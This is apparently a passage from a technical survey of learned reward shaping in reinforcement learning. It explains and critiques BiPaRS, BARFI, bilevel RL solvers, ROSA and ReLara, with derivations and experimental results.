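PGRD and LIRPG build a reward from scratch. Often, though, a designer already has a shaping reward, such as a bonus for pushing a pole upright, but doesn't know how large it should be or in which states it is wrong. BiPaRS (Hu et al., 2020) and BARFI (Gupta et al., 2023) take such a reward as given and learn how much weight to give it.

### A weight for every state and action

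BiPaRS (bilevel optimization of parameterized reward shaping) learns a shaping weight function $z_\eta$. The agent trains on $R + z_\eta(s,a)\,f(s,a)$, where $f$ is the hint, and the outer level evaluates the weights by true return alone. A weight above 1 amplifies the hint, and a negative weight reverses it. Since the weight may differ for every state and action, $z_\eta f$ can equal any reward function wherever $f$ is not zero. For example, if the hint is 0.1 and the best shaping reward is 3, the weight would be 30. In principle, this is the optimal reward problem, with the hint determining where the optimizer starts. Where $f = 0$, the shaping term is zero whatever the weight. In practice, the weights come from a small neural network, which limits how abruptly they can vary.

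The product $z_\eta f$ is generally not a potential difference, so BiPaRS does not guarantee policy invariance. In the pole task it could hardly be one, because the hint depends on the push. If the designer supplies a true potential difference, a constant weight $c$ preserves the form, since $c\left(\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\right)$ is shaping with the potential $c\Phi$. A weight that varies from state to state destroys the form, because the agent gains a state's potential at one weight on arrival and loses it at another on departure, so a loop can yield a net gain in shaping reward.

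Hu and colleagues prove that the gradient of the outer score is

$$\nabla_\eta J = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\left[\nabla_\eta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; Q^\pi(s,a)\right],$$

where the expectation runs over the states and actions that the trained policy visits, with later visits discounted. This is the ordinary policy-gradient formula with $\eta$ in place of $\theta$, and $Q^\pi$ counts task rewards only. It says to change the weights so that actions with a high true value become more likely. The difficulty is the factor $\nabla_\eta \log \pi_\theta$, since the weights affect the policy only through training.

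### Three approximations of the missing factor

The cheapest approximation, *explicit mapping*, gives the policy the weight as an extra input, so that it chooses actions from $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, z_\eta(s))$. The chain rule then supplies the derivative directly:

$$\nabla_\eta \log \pi_\theta = \nabla_z \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s,z)\;\nabla_\eta z_\eta(s)$$

The computation grows only with $m$, the number of parameters in the weight function. But this derivative measures how the policy changes with its input, not how training on a different reward would have changed it. Because the weight is an input to the policy, $\eta$ becomes a set of policy parameters, and the outer update is an ordinary policy-gradient step on the true return. Explicit mapping can therefore improve the agent even if the shaped reward gets no better.

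*Meta-gradient learning* differentiates one round of policy training and treats the policy before that round as a constant. For a batch of $N$ state-action pairs, where $(s_{i,t}, a_{i,t})$ is the pair that follows the $i$-th one after $t$ steps and $\psi_i$ is the gradient of the log-probability of its action,

$$\frac{d\theta'}{d\eta} \approx \alpha\sum_{i=1}^N \psi_i \sum_t \gamma^t f(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})\,\nabla_\eta z_\eta(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})^{\top}.$$

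This is LIRPG's derivative with $z_\eta f$ as the learned reward. BiPaRS estimates the other factor by running the new policy in the unshaped environment instead of reusing the old episode, which takes more interaction but avoids LIRPG's bias.

The full derivative is a matrix with one row for each of the $n$ policy parameters and one column for each of the $m$ weight parameters. BiPaRS avoids building this matrix by first taking the dot product of each $\psi_i$ with the gradient of the true return, then multiplying the result by the gradient of the weights. This reduces the computation from order $Nnm$ to order $N(n+m)$.

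The earlier task with two actions, worth 1 and 0, shows how the update handles a harmful hint. Suppose there is one weight $z$, and the hint gives $f_1$ for the good action and $f_2$ for the bad one. When the policy picks each action half the time, its average step is $\frac{\alpha}{4}\left(1 + z(f_1 - f_2)\right)$, and for small $\alpha$ the meta-gradient is about $\frac{\alpha}{16}(f_1 - f_2)$. If the hint favours the bad action, then $f_1 < f_2$ and the weight falls. It can fall below zero, which reverses the hint so that the shaping reward favours the good action.

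*Incremental meta-gradient learning* also counts the influence of earlier weights on the policy before the update. It keeps a running derivative $h = d\theta/d\eta$, which starts at zero, and updates it after each round:

$$h \leftarrow \left(I + \alpha\sum_i \tilde Q_i\,\nabla^2_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)\right)h + \alpha\sum_i \psi_i\,\nabla_\eta \tilde Q_i^{\top}$$

Here $\tilde Q_i$ is the shaped action value of the $i$-th pair. The last term is the one-round derivative from before, and the bracket propagates the old influence through the new update. The matrix of second derivatives makes this computationally demanding, with a complexity that Hu and colleagues put at the order of $Nn^3$. For a simulated humanoid, they had to shrink the policy network to two layers of 32 units and drop the second-derivative term, which leaves a running sum of one-round derivatives.

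### Good, harmful and random hints

The first tests used the pole-balancing task with its hint of 0.1 per helpful push. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps, training took 1.2 million steps, and all results are averages over 20 runs. When the agent chose between two pushes, PPO without shaping levelled off at 170 steps per episode. Every shaping method, including simply adding the hint, came close to 200, so learning the weights brought no clear advantage. The weights did move in the right direction. When the agent could push with any strength, they rose on average from 1 to 1.5 under meta-gradient learning and to 1.8 under the incremental version.

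Hu and colleagues then reversed the hint, subtracting 0.1 from the reward for each push that brought the pole closer to upright. Agents that received this reward unweighted performed poorly throughout. When agents could choose pushes of any strength, explicit mapping reached 130 steps and both meta-gradient versions got close to 180, about what PPO achieves without a hint. When agents had only two pushes to choose from, the meta-gradient versions did better than unshaped PPO. The learned weights became negative, as in the two-action example. New agents trained with these weights fixed from the start learned faster than unshaped PPO and ended with better policies.

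Hints drawn at random between −1 and 1 were harder to use. Explicit mapping reached about 170 steps when the agent could push with any strength. When the agent had only two pushes to choose from, all three versions reached 150 steps, which was better than the other shaping methods but worse than the 170 that PPO reached without a hint.

The comparison between good and bad hints also relied on some outside knowledge. Hu and colleagues set the weight function's learning rate 50 times as high in the harmful and random tests as in the test with the good hint. They say they wanted the weights to move away from 1 quickly. Someone who doesn't know whether a hint is harmful would not know which learning rate to choose.

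These tests also did not need a separate weight for every state. Hu and colleagues tried replacing the weight function with a single adjustable number, which learned better and faster than all their other methods with both the good hint and the reversed one. They then built a test in which the hint was correct when the pole leaned right and reversed when it leaned left, so no single number could suit both cases. The full weight functions did best in this test, and the weights varied considerably with the cart's position and the pole's angle.

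The last tests used five simulated robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with a hint that rewards an average joint torque below 0.25, which conflicts with moving fast. BiPaRS limited the weights to between −1 and 1, and each result averages ten runs. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, both meta-gradient versions did far better than the baselines. Their torque first fell, in line with the hint, then rose as the weights changed. Hu and colleagues note that the hint makes the tasks harder and that the scores may not match the best in the field. The experiment is stronger evidence that the method can recover from a bad hint than that such a hint helps.

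### Differentiating at convergence

BiPaRS differentiates through the steps of training. BARFI (behavior alignment reward function's implicit optimization) instead differentiates the condition that training has finished. The agent receives a blend of three rewards:

$$r_\eta(s,a) = b_\eta(s,a) + y_\eta(s)\,R(s,a) + z_\eta(s)\,f(s,a)$$

The first term is a free learned reward like LIRPG's, and the other two weight the task reward and the hint. As mentioned earlier, the outer level also chooses the agent's discount factor $\hat\gamma$, with a penalty on large values:

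$$\max_{\eta,\,\hat\gamma}\; J(\theta^*(\eta,\hat\gamma)) - \lambda_\gamma\hat\gamma$$

In the experiments $\hat\gamma$ started at 0.99 and fell as learning progressed.

Gupta and colleagues argue that the blend can also correct faults in the learning algorithm. Practical policy-gradient methods omit the factor $\gamma^t$ that weights step $t$ in the exact gradient, so their updates do not follow the gradient of any objective. For a given policy, setting $\hat\gamma = 0$ restores the exact gradient if the reward is the action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ times the ratio of discounted to undiscounted visits to $(s,a)$. A similar reward corrects for data collected by another policy. These results show that suitable rewards exist, but they have limited practical use because the rewards depend on the current policy's action values. The outer level would have to compute those values and revise the reward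 after every update.

To find the gradient, let $\Delta(\theta,\eta)$ be the average direction of the agent's update. Training has converged when $\Delta(\theta^*(\eta),\eta) = 0$. This holds for every $\eta$, so the total derivative of the left-hand side is zero as well:

$$\frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial\eta} + \frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial\theta}\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\eta} = 0$$

With $K = -\partial\Delta/\partial\theta$, which describes how sharply the inner objective curves around its maximum, solving for the unknown factor gives

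$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\eta} = K^{-1}\frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial\eta}, \qquad \frac{dJ}{d\eta} = \nabla_\theta J^{\top} K^{-1}\frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial\eta}.$$

For a policy with a million parameters, however, $K$ has a trillion entries. BARFI approximates its inverse by the Neumann series, the matrix version of the geometric series:

$$K^{-1} = c\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}(I - cK)^i$$

Here $c$ is a number small enough to make the series converge. If the program multiplies from the left, starting with $\nabla_\theta J^{\top}$, it only has to compute products of a vector with $K$. Automatic differentiation computes these without constructing the matrix, so time and memory grow in proportion to the number of parameters.

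The accuracy of the approximation depends on how many terms of the series are kept. In the pole-balancing and grid experiments, Gupta and colleagues used $c = 0.0005$ and stopped after the fifth power. Those six terms give 98% of the exact inverse in a direction of curvature 1,000, but only 0.3% in a direction of curvature 1. As a result, the truncated series weights the flatter direction only about three times as heavily as the steeper one, while the exact inverse would weight it 1,000 times as heavily. If all curvatures are well below 300, the truncated inverse is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and BARFI moves in nearly the same direction as a meta-gradient through a single update. The curvatures in these experiments are unknown, so it is unclear how much the assumption of convergence contributed to the results.

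Training doesn't fully converge either. After an initial phase with the hint added to the task reward, the agent starts from its previous policy each time the blend changes and makes 15 updates on stored episodes before the next change. Gupta and colleagues assume that a small change in the blend changes the solution only slightly.

### BARFI's scores and a baseline that failed

The main comparison used two tasks with two hints each. In CartPole, a pole-balancing task with episodes of up to 500 steps, one hint gave +5 for agreeing with a hand-tuned controller that solves the task and −1 for disagreeing. The other hint was misleading because it reversed the signs, giving −5 for agreeing and +1 for disagreeing. In MountainCar, where reaching the hilltop earns 1, one hint rewarded pushing in the direction the car is already moving, a strategy known to work, and the other rewarded speed.

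| Method | CartPole, good hint | CartPole, misleading hint | MountainCar, push hint | MountainCar, speed hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Hint added to task reward | 498.9 | 9.04 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Hint used as a potential | 8.98 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

BARFI was the only method that did well in every column. With the good hint, it did slightly worse than plain addition. With the misleading hint, plain addition penalized balancing the pole. Each step of correct control earned 1 for the task but lost 5 for the hint, while pushing the wrong way earned 2 per step until the pole fell.

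The last row looks like a serious indictment of potential-based shaping, but three of its four scores come from potentials that depend on the action. Gupta and colleagues used

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$$

with the hint as $\Phi$. According to Hu and colleagues, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan proposed this form in 2003 as a way to give advice about actions. The terms still cancel along a trajectory, but what remains is the potential of the first state *and action*:

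$$\tilde Q^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - \Phi(s,a)$$

An ordinary potential subtracts the same number from the value of every action in a state, but $\Phi(s,a)$ can subtract a different number for each action. Suppose the good push has a true value of 60 and the bad one 58. If their potentials are 5 and −1, their shaped values are 55 and 59, so the agent prefers the bad push. To choose correctly, it has to add $\Phi(s,a)$ back before comparing actions, which the baseline did not do.

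A policy-gradient agent has the same problem. It reinforces each action by the return that follows, which shaping changes to $G_t - \Phi(s_t,a_t)$. The bonus for choosing a recommended action, $\gamma\Phi(s_t,a_t)$, is added to the previous step's reward, so the agent credits the choice only with the subtracted $\Phi(s_t,a_t)$. The good hint therefore penalizes good pushes by 5, and the misleading one rewards them by 5. This predicts the pattern in the table, where the good hint gave 8.98 and the misleading one a perfect 500. For an agent that uses full returns, adding the potential back would leave $G_t$ and remove the shaping altogether.

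Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold for action-dependent potentials. They attribute the failure to discounting, which makes $\gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$ negative when the agent follows the advice twice in a row. With a potential of 5 and $\gamma = 0.99$, however, this reduces the reward by only 0.05 per step, compared with a task reward of 1. The missing correction explains far more of the failure. These three scores do not test the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell, because it concerns potentials that depend only on the state.

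The MountainCar speed hint does depend on the state alone, so the theorem applies to it. But an agent that learns from full returns and never reaches the hilltop gets, on average, no more guidance from such a potential than it would without shaping. The score of 0.00 is evidence about how fast the agent learns, and it is consistent with the theory.

Hu and colleagues also compared BiPaRS with a method that learns action-dependent potentials whose differences reproduce a given reward. This method did poorly with the reversed pole hint. A potential that reproduces harmful advice is also harmful unless something corrects the choice of action.

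### Partly wrong hints and a larger robot

BARFI's learned weights are easiest to inspect on a grid. In one test, agents earned 100 for reaching the goal, and the designer added 50 for entering the central squares, meant as a stepping stone. Agents that received both rewards circled the centre. BARFI gave the added reward a negative weight there, and its agents learned to reach the goal. In another test, the designer's extra reward drew the agent back toward the start in one part of the grid and toward the goal in the rest. BARFI learned weights that cancelled the extra reward near the start. A single weight for the whole grid would have had to cancel the useful part too.

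Gupta and colleagues then tested HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with a neural-network policy. The task reward was for forward movement, and the shaping reward was a penalty for strong torques. All methods learned when the penalty was its usual size. When it was quadrupled, only BARFI and a variant that differentiates through every stored training step made progress, over 15 trials. The variant's time and memory use grew with the number of inner updates. The combined reward had only two adjustable constants, a bonus and a weight on the penalty, and the discount factor was fixed. The test therefore shows that the implicit gradient works with a neural-network policy, but not whether BARFI can learn a detailed weight function for a task of this size.

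### Choosing weights without a gradient

An outer optimizer with so few numbers to set doesn't need derivatives of the training process. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses this approach for language models, which usually receive one reward for a whole answer. Explanation methods such as SHAP, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction, score every token (a word or piece of a word). The shaped reward is a weighted combination of these scores. Bayesian optimization chooses which weights to try next based on the results of earlier trials, and the lower level trains the language model with them.

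The outer score can also come from environments not used for training. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains each policy on one set of environments and scores the shaping by the policy's performance on separate validation environments. Under this score, the best training reward may differ from the task reward even for an agent that learns perfectly, because the best policy for the training environments may do badly elsewhere. In *Reward Training Wheels* (2025), a method for robots, a teacher agent sets the weights of several auxiliary rewards while the student learns. It chooses them based on past weights and the rewards the student obtained with them.

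### Solvers with convergence proofs

Neither Hu and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues prove that following their approximate gradients leads the outer level to a solution. Since 2024, more theoretical work on this question has appeared under the name bilevel reinforcement learning. PARL, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues published in 2024, still needed the inverse matrix $K^{-1}$, but most later solvers avoid second derivatives.

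One way relies on the closed form that the best policy takes when the agent has a bonus for randomness, here with weight $\tau$. Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, differentiate it:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \exp\left(\frac{Q^*_\eta(s,a) - V^*_\eta(s)}{\tau}\right), \qquad \nabla_\eta \log \pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\nabla_\eta Q^*_\eta(s,a) - \nabla_\eta V^*_\eta(s)}{\tau}$$

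The second equation gives the factor that Hu's theorem leaves unspecified. They also show that $\nabla_\eta Q^*_\eta(s,a)$ is the expected discounted sum of the reward gradients $\nabla_\eta r_\eta$ along trajectories starting from $(s,a)$, so an agent can estimate it from experience the same way it estimates a value. If $\eta$ parameterizes a potential, both gradients in the numerator equal $-\nabla_\eta\Phi_\eta(s)$ and their difference is zero, so the outer objective is again flat in $\eta$.

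The other way compares two policies. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, train one policy $\pi$ on the shaped reward and a second, $\pi_w$, on the shaped reward plus a small multiple $w$ of the outer score. When that score is the true return, the outer step follows

$$\frac{1}{w}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla_\eta r_\eta\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla_\eta r_\eta\right]\right).$$

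This raises the reward for whatever the second policy does more often than the first does. All updates run in a single loop, so the agent doesn't have to finish training before each change to the reward.

In this comparison, a larger $w$ makes the gradient less accurate, while a smaller one amplifies the sampling noise. With $B$ samples, the squared error is of order $w^2 + 1/(w^2B)$. Reducing it to $\varepsilon$ requires $w^2 \approx \varepsilon$ and $B \approx \varepsilon^{-2}$, so about $\varepsilon^{-1}$ outer steps use about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ samples in total. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* avoids this trade-off by using the closed-form policy, which leaves an error of order $1/B$ and reduces the total to about $\varepsilon^{-2}$. Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement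 Learning*, reach the same total while keeping the comparison. They evaluate both policies on the same trajectories, so most of the noise cancels in the difference.

In the following table, $\varepsilon$ is the target for the squared gradient of the outer objective. The bounds leave out logarithmic factors.

| Solver | States and actions | Agent's objective | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Finite | Fixed bonus for randomness | $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ |
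| Zeng and colleagues | Finite | Fixed bonus for randomness | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ |
| Zeng and colleagues | Finite | Bonus that shrinks to zero | $\varepsilon^{-10}$ |
| *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* | Continuous | Fixed bonus for randomness | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ |
| Gaur and colleagues | Continuous states, finite actions | Fixed penalty for leaving a reference policy | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ |

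Only the method in the third row solves the problem without permanently changing the agent's objective, and Zeng and colleagues describe its proof as the first of that kind. Making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller multiplies its bound on the number of samples by ten billion, compared with a hundred for the methods in the last two rows.

The assumptions have also become weaker, though not uniformly. Many of the proofs use the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which requires the squared gradient to be at least some constant times the distance from the best attainable value, so training cannot get stuck at a poor stationary point. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* drops this condition for the outer objective. It also allows policies that cannot represent the closed form exactly, but this adds an error that grows with the mismatch. Gaur and colleagues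 show by counterexample that the inner objective can have a suboptimal stationary point even when the policy is smooth, all actions have positive probability, and the values are exactly representable. They replace the PL condition with curvature derived from the penalty. This requires a strong enough penalty, and the result concerns only the best policy within a limited region around the reference policy.

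Zeng and colleagues assume that the matrix of second derivatives of the agent's objective is invertible for all policy parameters, although their algorithm never computes this matrix. As stated, the assumption fails for the policies they analyse, which apply a softmax to a table of numbers. Adding 1 to every number in a state's row leaves the policy unchanged, so the objective has zero curvature in that direction and the matrix is not invertible. Restricting the assumption to parameter changes that alter the policy would remove this particular problem.

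For reward shaping, the scope of these results matters more than the rates. Yang and colleagues list shaping as one application, with an arbitrary smooth auxiliary reward at the lower level and the original task at the upper level. The theorems guarantee that the outer gradient becomes small, but not that the learned reward is the best one or that it has the same optimal policies as the task. The outer objective depends only on the fully trained policy, so it does not measure whether the reward speeds up learning.

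Most of the experiments use the outer level for a different purpose, fitting a reward to people's preferences between pairs of trajectories. One result is still relevant to shaping because it shows that a reward can train an agent well while describing those preferences poorly. On the Atari game BeamRider, Yang and colleagues compared their solver with an older method that fits the reward and trains the policy in separate phases. The older method's reward predicted about 85% of the preferences correctly, while the new solver's reward predicted only about 54%, barely better than chance. Yet agents trained with the new solver scored 8,460 points on average, against 6,125 for the older method. Yang and colleagues attribute the higher score to the part of the gradient that accounts for the policy's response, which leads the reward to encourage exploration.

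## A second agent that chooses the shaping reward

BARFI and the solvers with convergence proofs estimate how a trained policy responds to a change in its reward. Another approach has a second reinforcement learning agent choose the reward. This agent is meant to discover useful shaping by trial and error. The best-known example, ROSA (reinforcement learning optimising shaping algorithm), uses a shaping reward designed to cancel along every trajectory, as a difference of potentials does. A later method, ReLara, drops that restriction.

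### A game between a Controller and a Shaper

Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners*, describe ROSA as a Markov game, which extends a Markov decision process to several agents with their own rewards. The Controller is the ordinary agent, which acts in the environment and learns the task. The Shaper has no direct effect on the environment. At each step it observes the state and picks a number $a^2_t$, where the superscript marks the second agent and is not a square. The Controller then receives the shaping reward

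$$F_t = a^2_t - \gamma^{-1}a^2_{t-1}.$$

A separate switching policy decides in which states to turn the shaping on. Once on, the shaping turns off with a fixed probability at each step. The Controller trains on $R + F_t I_t$, where $I_t$ is 1 while the shaping is on and 0 otherwise. The switch is meant to make the Shaper's problem smaller, because the Shaper only has to learn reward sizes for the states where shaping is useful.

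The Shaper's own reward at each step is

$$R + F_t I_t - c_t + L(s_t).$$

The cost $c_t$ is 1 when the switch turns on and 0 at all other times. $L$ is a novelty bonus that shrinks as a state is visited more often. In one version, random network distillation (RND), a network learns to imitate a second network with fixed random weights. The bonus is the first network's error in a state, which is low only in states like those it has trained on. Only the Shaper receives the bonus, whereas curiosity methods give it to the agent that acts.

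### How the shaping rewards cancel

Discounting turns the shaping reward into $\gamma^t a^2_t - \gamma^{t-1}a^2_{t-1}$, so successive terms cancel, as they do with a potential. If the shaping turns on at step $\sigma$ and off at step $\tau$, the sum is

$$\sum_{t=\sigma}^{\tau}\gamma^t F_t = \gamma^{\tau}a^2_{\tau} - \gamma^{\sigma-1}a^2_{\sigma-1}.$$

The last term is zero because the Shaper's action counts as zero while the shaping is off. Mguni and colleagues also require the Shaper's action to be zero whenever the switch changes, which removes the other term and makes the whole sum zero.

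Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the Shaper's actions are 0, 2 and 0:

| Step | Shaper's action | Shaping reward | Discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | +1.8 |
| 2 | 0 | −2.22 | −1.8 |

If the episode ends after step 1, the Controller keeps the 1.8. Setting the Shaper's last action to zero prevents this, as a zero terminal potential does. In the example, the term that cancels the 1.8 falls on the step at which the shaping turns off. The proof counts that term, but the Controller's objective as printed multiplies it by $I_t = 0$, so the 1.8 would not be cancelled.

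The construction is closely related to potential-based shaping, with the Shaper's action as the potential. Since $F_t = \gamma^{-1}(\gamma a^2_t - a^2_{t-1})$, the Controller receives the potential-based reward for each move one step late, and the factor $\gamma^{-1}$ cancels the extra discounting caused by the delay.

### Does the Controller keep the same optimal policies?

Mguni and colleagues claim that the Controller's optimal policies are the same for every Shaper policy. This is correct for the construction as written and requires few assumptions. The shaping terms cancel along each trajectory, as they do with Devlin and Kudenko's changing potentials, so the Shaper may follow any policy and neither agent has to converge. Both terms must use the same realized action and the Controller's discount factor, and the shaping must end before the episode does.

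The argument compares the returns of whole policies. A Controller that learns values by bootstrapping also needs to observe enough to predict its rewards. Mguni and colleagues define the Controller's policy on the state alone, while the values in their proofs depend on the state and the switch. Even the state and the switch are not always enough, because the next repayment depends on the Shaper's previous action.

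For example, suppose the Controller can reach a state J from X, where the Shaper's action is 2, or from Y, where it is 0. The Shaper's action at J is 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a Controller that arrives from X has 2.22 subtracted from its reward, and one that arrives from Y has nothing subtracted. If most visits come from X, a value function that takes only the state as input will put J's value about 2.22 too low for arrivals from Y. At Y, the Controller will then underestimate the move to J by about 2 and may take a worse route, although the true ranking of policies has not changed. Including the Shaper's last action in the Controller's input would solve this.

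### What the Shaper gains by shaping

The paper also claims that the Shaper's best policy maximizes the Controller's true return. The proof cancels $F$ and assumes that the novelty bonus is exactly zero after enough visits to a state and that the number of switch activations, $K$, is finite. It then writes the Shaper's payoff as the true return minus $K/(1-\gamma)$ and treats the second term as a constant. But the switching penalty depends on the Shaper's own policy, and a Shaper that never turns the shaping on incurs no penalty.

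This error matters because the Shaper's best reply to any Controller is never to shape. Only the Controller's actions affect the environment, so against a fixed Controller the Shaper cannot change the task rewards or the novelty bonuses. Its shaping rewards cancel, so it can change only the switching cost, which is lowest when it never shapes. Shaping can help only by changing how the Controller learns, which the payoffs at a stable point of the game do not measure.

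The same difficulty arises in training. Mguni and colleagues train both agents with PPO on the same batches of experience. While a batch is being collected, the Controller's policy is fixed and doesn't depend on the Shaper's action. The Shaper's actions therefore don't affect the distribution of later task rewards and bonuses, so on average only the shaping reward and the switching cost contribute to its policy gradient. This makes it unclear how the Shaper could learn which rewards help, a problem Mguni and colleagues don't discuss. LIRPG avoids it by differentiating through the agent's update.

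### Can shaping make performance worse?

Mguni and colleagues also claim that, after a finite number of learning steps, the shaped Controller never has a lower true return than an unshaped one. They first argue that shaping cannot lower the return at the stable point of the game. They then note that for every $\varepsilon$ there is a step $M$ beyond which the shaped return is within $\varepsilon$ of its limit, and conclude that the gap is zero from step $M$ on because $\varepsilon$ is arbitrary.

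That conclusion doesn't follow, since a smaller $\varepsilon$ generally needs a larger $M$. Suppose the true return after $n$ steps is $1 - 0.5^n$ without shaping and $1 - 0.9^n$ with it. Both returns approach 1, but the shaped agent's is lower at every step. After ten steps, it is 0.65, while the unshaped agent's is 0.999. It follows only that the two agents end up equally good if both converge to optimal policies.

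Another theorem addresses whether the two agents converge, but for a simpler algorithm than the one in the experiments. The proof combines the agents into one decision problem, with a single table of values for each state, switch position and Controller action. A further result replaces the table with a linear function, but it assumes that the states come from a stationary process, which excludes a Controller whose policy is still changing. The experiments instead train separate neural networks for the Controller, the switch and the reward size.

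One step in the proof is also false as stated. It bounds the difference between shaping and not shaping by the difference between two value functions. If those functions were identical, the bound would make the two choices equally good, despite the switching cost. The proof doesn't need this step, because the maximum of two contractions is a contraction.

### The printed algorithm

The pseudocode in the appendix differs from the construction that the proofs cover. Its shaping reward for the current move is $\gamma a^2_{t+1} - a^2_t$, which is the usual potential-based form and avoids the delay that caused trouble at J. However, it samples the Shaper's action twice for the same state, once for the arrival term and once for the departure term. If the Shaper's policy is stochastic, the two terms cancel only on average.

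The discount factors don't match either. The shaping reward uses 0.95 and the Controller 0.99, so the Controller loses an extra 0.04 times the next Shaper action on every shaped step. The program also standardizes rewards and clips them to between −1 and 1. Clipping alone can stop the shaping rewards from canceling, because it cuts a gain of 2 to 1 but leaves two losses of 1 unchanged.

The switch causes the most serious problem, since the pseudocode never sets the Shaper's action to zero when the shaping turns on or off. Suppose the shaping is on in state A and off in state B, and the Shaper's actions there are 0 and 2. A move from A to B gets a shaping reward of $0.95 \times 2 = 1.9$. The move back gets no shaping reward, because the shaping is off in B. A Controller that goes back and forth gains 1.9 per round trip, which is the circling-bicycle problem again. The Shaper's reward includes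 the same 1.9.

Mguni and colleagues also report using a Shaper with one possible action, although elsewhere they list several integers. With a single action $c$, the printed formula gives $0.95c - c = -0.05c$ in every shaped state, so before rescaling the Shaper could only choose where to impose a fixed penalty. Bahrpeyma says that ROSA converges under its own assumptions but doesn't claim exact invariance for it, which describes the theory fairly but gives the pseudocode too much credit.

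### Mazes and video games

The experiments start with three mazes. The first has an easily reached goal worth 0.5 and a harder one worth 1. Agents trained with ROSA at first went increasingly to the easy goal, then switched to the better one, and the Shaper placed its rewards along the path to it. In the second maze, a gateway joins two rooms, each step gives −0.01 and the goal gives 1. ROSA concentrated its shaping rewards around the gateway and solved the maze, while the competing methods failed. The third maze has a large region without any task reward. When an agent received the RND bonus directly, it spent its time exploring that region, whereas ROSA learned to ignore it.

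Mguni and colleagues then compared ROSA with PPO, two curiosity methods and LIRPG. They added BiPaRS only on Cartpole, the one task where they had a designer's hint to give it. Their Cartpole task has the same sparse reward as Hu and colleagues' task. ROSA clearly beat the best competing method on Cartpole and on the Atari game Gravitar, and performed about as well as the best on Super Mario and on Solaris, another Atari game. On Solaris, the curiosity methods started well but then deteriorated sharply, while ROSA's performance stayed steady.

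In ablation tests on a 25-by-25 grid, ROSA worked best with the RND bonus and less well with a bonus of $1/(\text{visits}+1)$, but it beat plain PPO even without a bonus. By the argument above, the bonus should have had no effect on the Shaper's updates on average. Either the bonus affects the updates in the code in some way that the pseudocode doesn't show, or the differences have another cause, such as noise.

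The switching cost has to be tuned for each environment. On the grid, ROSA did well only with costs between about 0.01 and 0.1, although the theory uses a cost of 1. In the maze with two goals, a version without the switch needed almost 50,000 more steps to reach an average return of 0.5. This suggests that choosing where to shape helps in practice, even though the switch complicates the guarantee.

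### A reward agent without cancellation

Ma, Sima and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with An Assistant Reward Agent*, introduced ReLara, in which a policy agent acts and a reward agent suggests a reward for each state and action. The policy agent trains on

$$R(s,a) + \beta r^S, \qquad r^S \sim \pi^S(\cdot \mid s,a),$$

where $\pi^S$ is the reward agent's policy. The suggestion $r^S$ must stay within fixed limits but need not cancel along a trajectory. With the default $\beta = 0.2$, an agent that receives a suggested reward of 1 on each of five steps earns as much as from a task reward of 1.

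Ma and colleagues say the learned policy stays consistent with the task because the reward agent trains only on task reward. ROSA's Shaper, by contrast, also trains on shaping rewards and novelty bonuses. But, as with BiPaRS, using only task reward at the outer level does not ensure policy invariance. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof of convergence.

The reward agent uses a critic $Q(s,a,r^S)$ to predict the future task reward after a suggestion, and learns to make suggestions with higher predictions. A suggestion could in principle affect later task reward by changing the policy agent's next update, so Ma and colleagues include the policy's parameters in their formal model.

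Their pseudocode removes that influence. It uses the stored suggestions only to train the reward agent, and every policy update draws new ones from the latest version of the reward agent. Given the state and action, a stored suggestion therefore has no effect on what happens next, and an exact critic would predict the same future reward for every suggestion. The reward agent can then learn to prefer one suggestion over another only through the critic's approximation errors or coincidences in the stored data, for example if recent suggestions happen to accompany a better-trained policy.

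Yet the rewards did come to look sensible. On Mountain Car, they were random at first, but by 100,000 steps the reward agent gave higher rewards to positions near the flag. The objective that Ma and colleagues describe doesn't explain this change.

ReLara had the highest average return over training on eight of ten tasks, each of which gives a reward only for achieving the target. The table shows five of them, along with the results for ROSA, PPO and soft actor-critic, the algorithm that ReLara's policy agent uses:

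| Task | ReLara | ROSA | PPO | Soft actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot crawls a long way | 64.07 | 0.64 | 1.80 | 20.73 |
| Humanoid stays upright | 160.31 | 152.38 | 138.13 | 4.59 |
| Robot arm touches a random point | 103.56 | 0.27 | 110.44 | 45.03 |
| Robot arm pushes a cube to a target | 58.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Mountain Car | 0.89 | −0.90 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

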